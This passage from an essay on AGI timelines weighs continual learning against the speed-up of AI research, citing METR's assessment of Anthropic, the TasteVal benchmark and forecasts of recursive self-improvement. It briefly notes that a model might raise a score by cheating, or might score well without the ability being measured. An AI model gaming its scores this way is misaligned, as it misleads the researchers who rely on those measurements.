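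Workarounds raise the figure again. Suppose a job certainly requires an agent to retain what it learns, and researchers have a 50% chance of achieving this by changing the weights. If they fail, there is a 40% chance that saved notes are good enough. The forecaster would then multiply the forecast by 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.4), or 0.7, instead of 0.5. This correction applies only if the forecaster's definition of AGI allows notes, which the AGI score doesn't.

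### Changing the order of events

These calculations assume that AGI comes after researchers have removed the obstacles, but those researchers might not be human. AI systems without human-like learning could automate AI research first, then produce a system that has it. In that case, continual learning could be necessary for AGI and still do little to delay it.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects this. In the conversation *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he says that limitations such as data inefficiency "will melt away relatively quickly" once AI has automated research and progress accelerates. People call this feedback recursive self-improvement, and they call a very fast version an intelligence explosion.

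Patel's own argument matters here because in 2025 he treated the lack of learning on the job as a reason to expect slow progress. He still thinks it holds models back in most jobs, but in November 2026 Patel argued that it need not hold them back in AI research:

1. AI already speeds up AI research. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who use AI most went from about $1,000 worth of internal coding agents a day to over $7,000 during the summer.
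2. AI systems have become extremely good at well-scoped problems, as the mathematical discoveries show.
3. AI research suits them even better than mathematics does. A new mathematical concept can matter more than a proof, but an AI laboratory mainly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, with or without a theory.
4. Researchers can measure whether a change worked. One measure is how well a model predicts text that they kept out of its training.
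5. Improvements spread beyond the task that prompted them. Engineers invented the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too.
6. Automated researchers could therefore fit as much progress as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6 into a single year. The resulting systems would be general in the way that people are.

Patel concludes that AI will be as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could happen as early as 2027.

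His example for the third step is the transformer itself. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas told him that people could have invented it two years before 2017, because many researchers had already identified attention as a way to pass information across long sequences. If so, the kind of association that models have shown in mathematics might be enough to find its successor. But Douglas made this judgment already knowing which ingredients had worked.

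The sixth step is the weakest. The first five make it likely that AI will improve whatever laboratories can measure quickly, but they don't show that learning over months can be measured quickly.

### METR's look inside Anthropic

The best evidence for Patel's first step comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. The team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models and figures on computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

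METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

The factor of two is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysing the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if the analysis includes other laboratories' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that one could argue from public models alone for a single jump with no lasting change in pace. The case for a lasting change depends on Anthropic's internal models.

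Outsiders also can't check much of the case. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

Doubling the pace of progress requires more than doubling researchers' output. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power. Suppose each used to double a model's effective computing power once a year, for two doublings in total. For the total to reach four while computing power still supplies one, better methods must supply three, three times as many as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three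 times to allow for uncertainty.

Better methods in turn require both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally,

speed of finding methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, finding methods at two to three times the pace takes four to nine times the labour. Each further improvement is also harder to find, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times the labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

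The two figures agree less than they seem to. If labour counted for two-thirds instead of half, tripling the speed would take about 5.2 times the labour, not nine times. Staff can also misjudge their own productivity, like the developers in the 2025 study who felt faster with AI but got less done.

The more serious limit for the question of memory is that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic could have doubled its pace on those tasks without making any progress on learning that continues over months.

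### Choosing experiments

Researchers who automate their work also have to hand over decisions about what to try next. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested part of this decision-making ability, which they call research taste. The model under test described experiments in words, and a separate agent, the same for every model, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results, so a model could not do better by being good at programming.

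Jaffe and Sherburn used eight open-ended problems, such as choosing training data for a language model, and allowed each attempt 40 hours on one high-end chip. They recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and took the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. If that expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model got a multiplier of 2.

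Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that.

The quality of the final results, measured against the expert's, showed no such acceleration and doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The two trends are compatible because progress on a problem usually slows down. If an expert spends the last 20 hours on a tiny improvement, a model that is only slightly better can reach the same score in half the time. The three-month doubling is therefore a poor guide to how quickly models' research is improving.

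Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' chosen solutions for new ideas. Most tuned or combined published methods, and some modified them. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The experts' solutions contained no inventions either, so the problems may not have required any.

The test leaves out other parts of a researcher's job:

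- The models didn't choose the problem. *rTaste* (2026), a test that lets agents decide what to investigate, points this out too.
- They usually knew how their work would be scored. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid this on four problems, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 dropped from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be chance, and the experts it was compared with had known the scoring method.
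- They judged evidence less carefully than the experts. The strongest people measured how much results varied from run to run and ignored smaller gains, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

Each attempt lasted at most five days, and the models could keep notes. TasteVal therefore supports the claim that a model can choose experiments well without months of learning on the job. It doesn't show whether a model could direct a research programme for a year.

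Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into a model that the AI Futures Project uses for forecasting. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance that it arrives before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the skills they didn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve as fast as the ones they did.

They also tried an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. They had to assume that its term for researcher quality didn't already include taste, which would otherwise have been counted twice. In that model, AI progress can sustain itself under most plausible assumptions if AI does all the research. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress can sustain itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. So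 memory could still slow the feedback if laboratories need people to carry lessons from one long project to the next.

### Lambert, Naam and Erdil

Nathan Lambert accepts much of Patel's argument. In Lambert (2026), *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, he predicts that models will be superhuman at engineering for large groups of chips within a few years. He thinks AI could automate the choice of architecture and data for today's kind of model in two to three years. He also calls models already superhuman at finding connections between small scientific communities that rarely interact.

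But Lambert doesn't think any of this will make models "dramatically different in nature". Engineers can measure how many words a chip produces per second, so AI will push that number close to its limit, making the same kind of system cheaper and faster. In his view, most near-term gains will come from running current tools on more computing power, not from models becoming much better at research.

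Lambert's reply works if human-like learning needs an idea unlike anything in today's models. It is weaker if ordinary improvements to notes, contexts and occasional retraining are enough, because he expects AI to speed up that kind of improvement. In 2026, models got better at learning from their own notes, which favours Patel a little, although this progress was in a board game rather than a job.

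In an earlier post, *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) adds a social explanation for the short forecasts, which is that the competitive culture of San Francisco's AI laboratories amplifies any concern about AI. Lambert also recalls that the main risks people warned of in 2023 and 2024 didn't arrive on schedule. This is a reason to discount the mood in the laboratories, but it doesn't affect METR's measurements.

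The futurist Ramez Naam is also sceptical in Naam (2026), *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post on Noah Smith's blog. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam as arguing that an intelligence explosion isn't imminent. Smith has come to doubt that the debate about AI safety should centre on one.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, quantifies a similar doubt in his conversation with Kokotajlo. He considers a case where computing power and the supply of data not generated by AI stay fixed. Better AI would use those resources more efficiently to produce still better AI, but the gains might run out before they amounted to ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance of such a speedup within three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

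It helps to separate whether AI will automate research from what would follow. For illustration, take a 50% chance of automation by 2028, a 60% chance of AGI by 2030 if it happens, and a 20% chance if it doesn't:

(0.5 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 40%

If automation has only a 20% chance, the total falls to 28%. If automation keeps its 50% chance but leads to AGI only 30% of the time, the total falls to 25%. Lambert's objection mostly lowers the chance that automation leads to AGI, so evidence that research is speeding up does little to answer it.

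### Is there anything to optimise?

In his November replies to critics, Patel discussed another objection, from Cindy Wu, that somebody has to define a score before anyone can improve it. The score must capture what people care about, and a model must not be able to raise it by cheating. Wu thinks most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into such scores, along with the data and practice environments they need.

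Patel answers that good measures exist. Besides testing how well a model predicts unseen text, researchers could test how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. In a study he commissioned of public training sets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, data explained more of the progress than design did. The data improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can do that work without being experts in anything else, so an automated researcher might be able to do it too.

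The study gives a good answer about data for predicting text. The measures are less convincing, because a model can do very well on one and still lack the ability it was meant to represent. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games in November, the same month that Patel said GPT-6 couldn't be his video editor. Small games may be too easy a version of his measure, and a harder version might work better. But Erdil expects AI to beat any game on the Steam store by the end of 2027, and his median date for full automation is still 2040, so he evidently doesn't think mastering games comes close to mastering work.

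Learning on the job is also slow to measure. A laboratory can test a change to a small model's text prediction within hours. If it wants to know whether an agent improves over six months as much as an employee does, each test takes six months. It could test 1,000 designs at once, but it could use the results to improve them only twice a year. Researchers could compress the six months into a simulation that runs in days, but they would then have to show that success in the simulation carries over to a real workplace. This slow feedback is the strongest reason to think automated research might improve reasoning and efficiency long before it improves continual learning.

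### Forecasts of different milestones

After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) updated the AI Futures Project's forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. A company with such an AI would rather rely on AI alone for its research than on the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

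Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at slightly below 50%, and warns that forecasters often mean different events when they compare dates. Khoja's forecast is for another milestone, AGI as defined by the ability list.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khoja | AGI, as a score above 95% | 50% by the end of 2028 | A breakthrough in memory storage |
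| Lifland and colleagues | AI that replaces the best AI researchers | Likely in 2027 | The speed-up at Anthropic continuing |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Gains in research spreading to other abilities |
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | Strong feedback from automated research |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 | The same feedback, which he expects to be weaker |
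| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 | Progress without an intelligence explosion |

Many of these forecasts are compatible. AI could replace Anthropic's researchers in 2027 and still score zero for memory storage at the end of 2028, so Lifland and colleagues could be right about research even if AI had not yet reached Khoja's milestone. Erdil's two figures are also consistent with each other, since they describe a small chance of very rapid change and a long wait if it doesn't come.

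New evidence about memory would affect these forecasts differently. If someone showed that saved notes let an agent improve as much over six months as an employee does, Khoja's forecast should hardly change, because the tests behind it exclude notes, but Patel would have much less reason to doubt that AI can do ordinary jobs. If researchers found a way to store experience in a model's weights, Khoja's milestone would come much closer. Lifland and colleagues' date for a superhuman researcher might barely move, since they base it on the current pace of research.

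The short forecasts also share evidence, so they aren't separate confirmations. Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. These methods aren't independent, because the February date comes from keeping only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate, and other methods use Anthropic's own figures. Lifland and colleagues say METR's report influenced them more than any other source, and Patel cites it first. If the true speed-up is 1.4 times instead of two, all these forecasts are probably too early.

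The AI Futures Project's earlier forecasts show how quickly such dates can move. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. At that point, even Kokotajlo's version of the forecasters' model gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as they now infer from METR's report. They haven't worked out why the model was wrong.

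Their 2025 scenario, "AI 2027", erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised that figure to about 75%. A forecaster who has been too early on one measure and too late on another within a year should probably give a wider range of dates than any single method produces.
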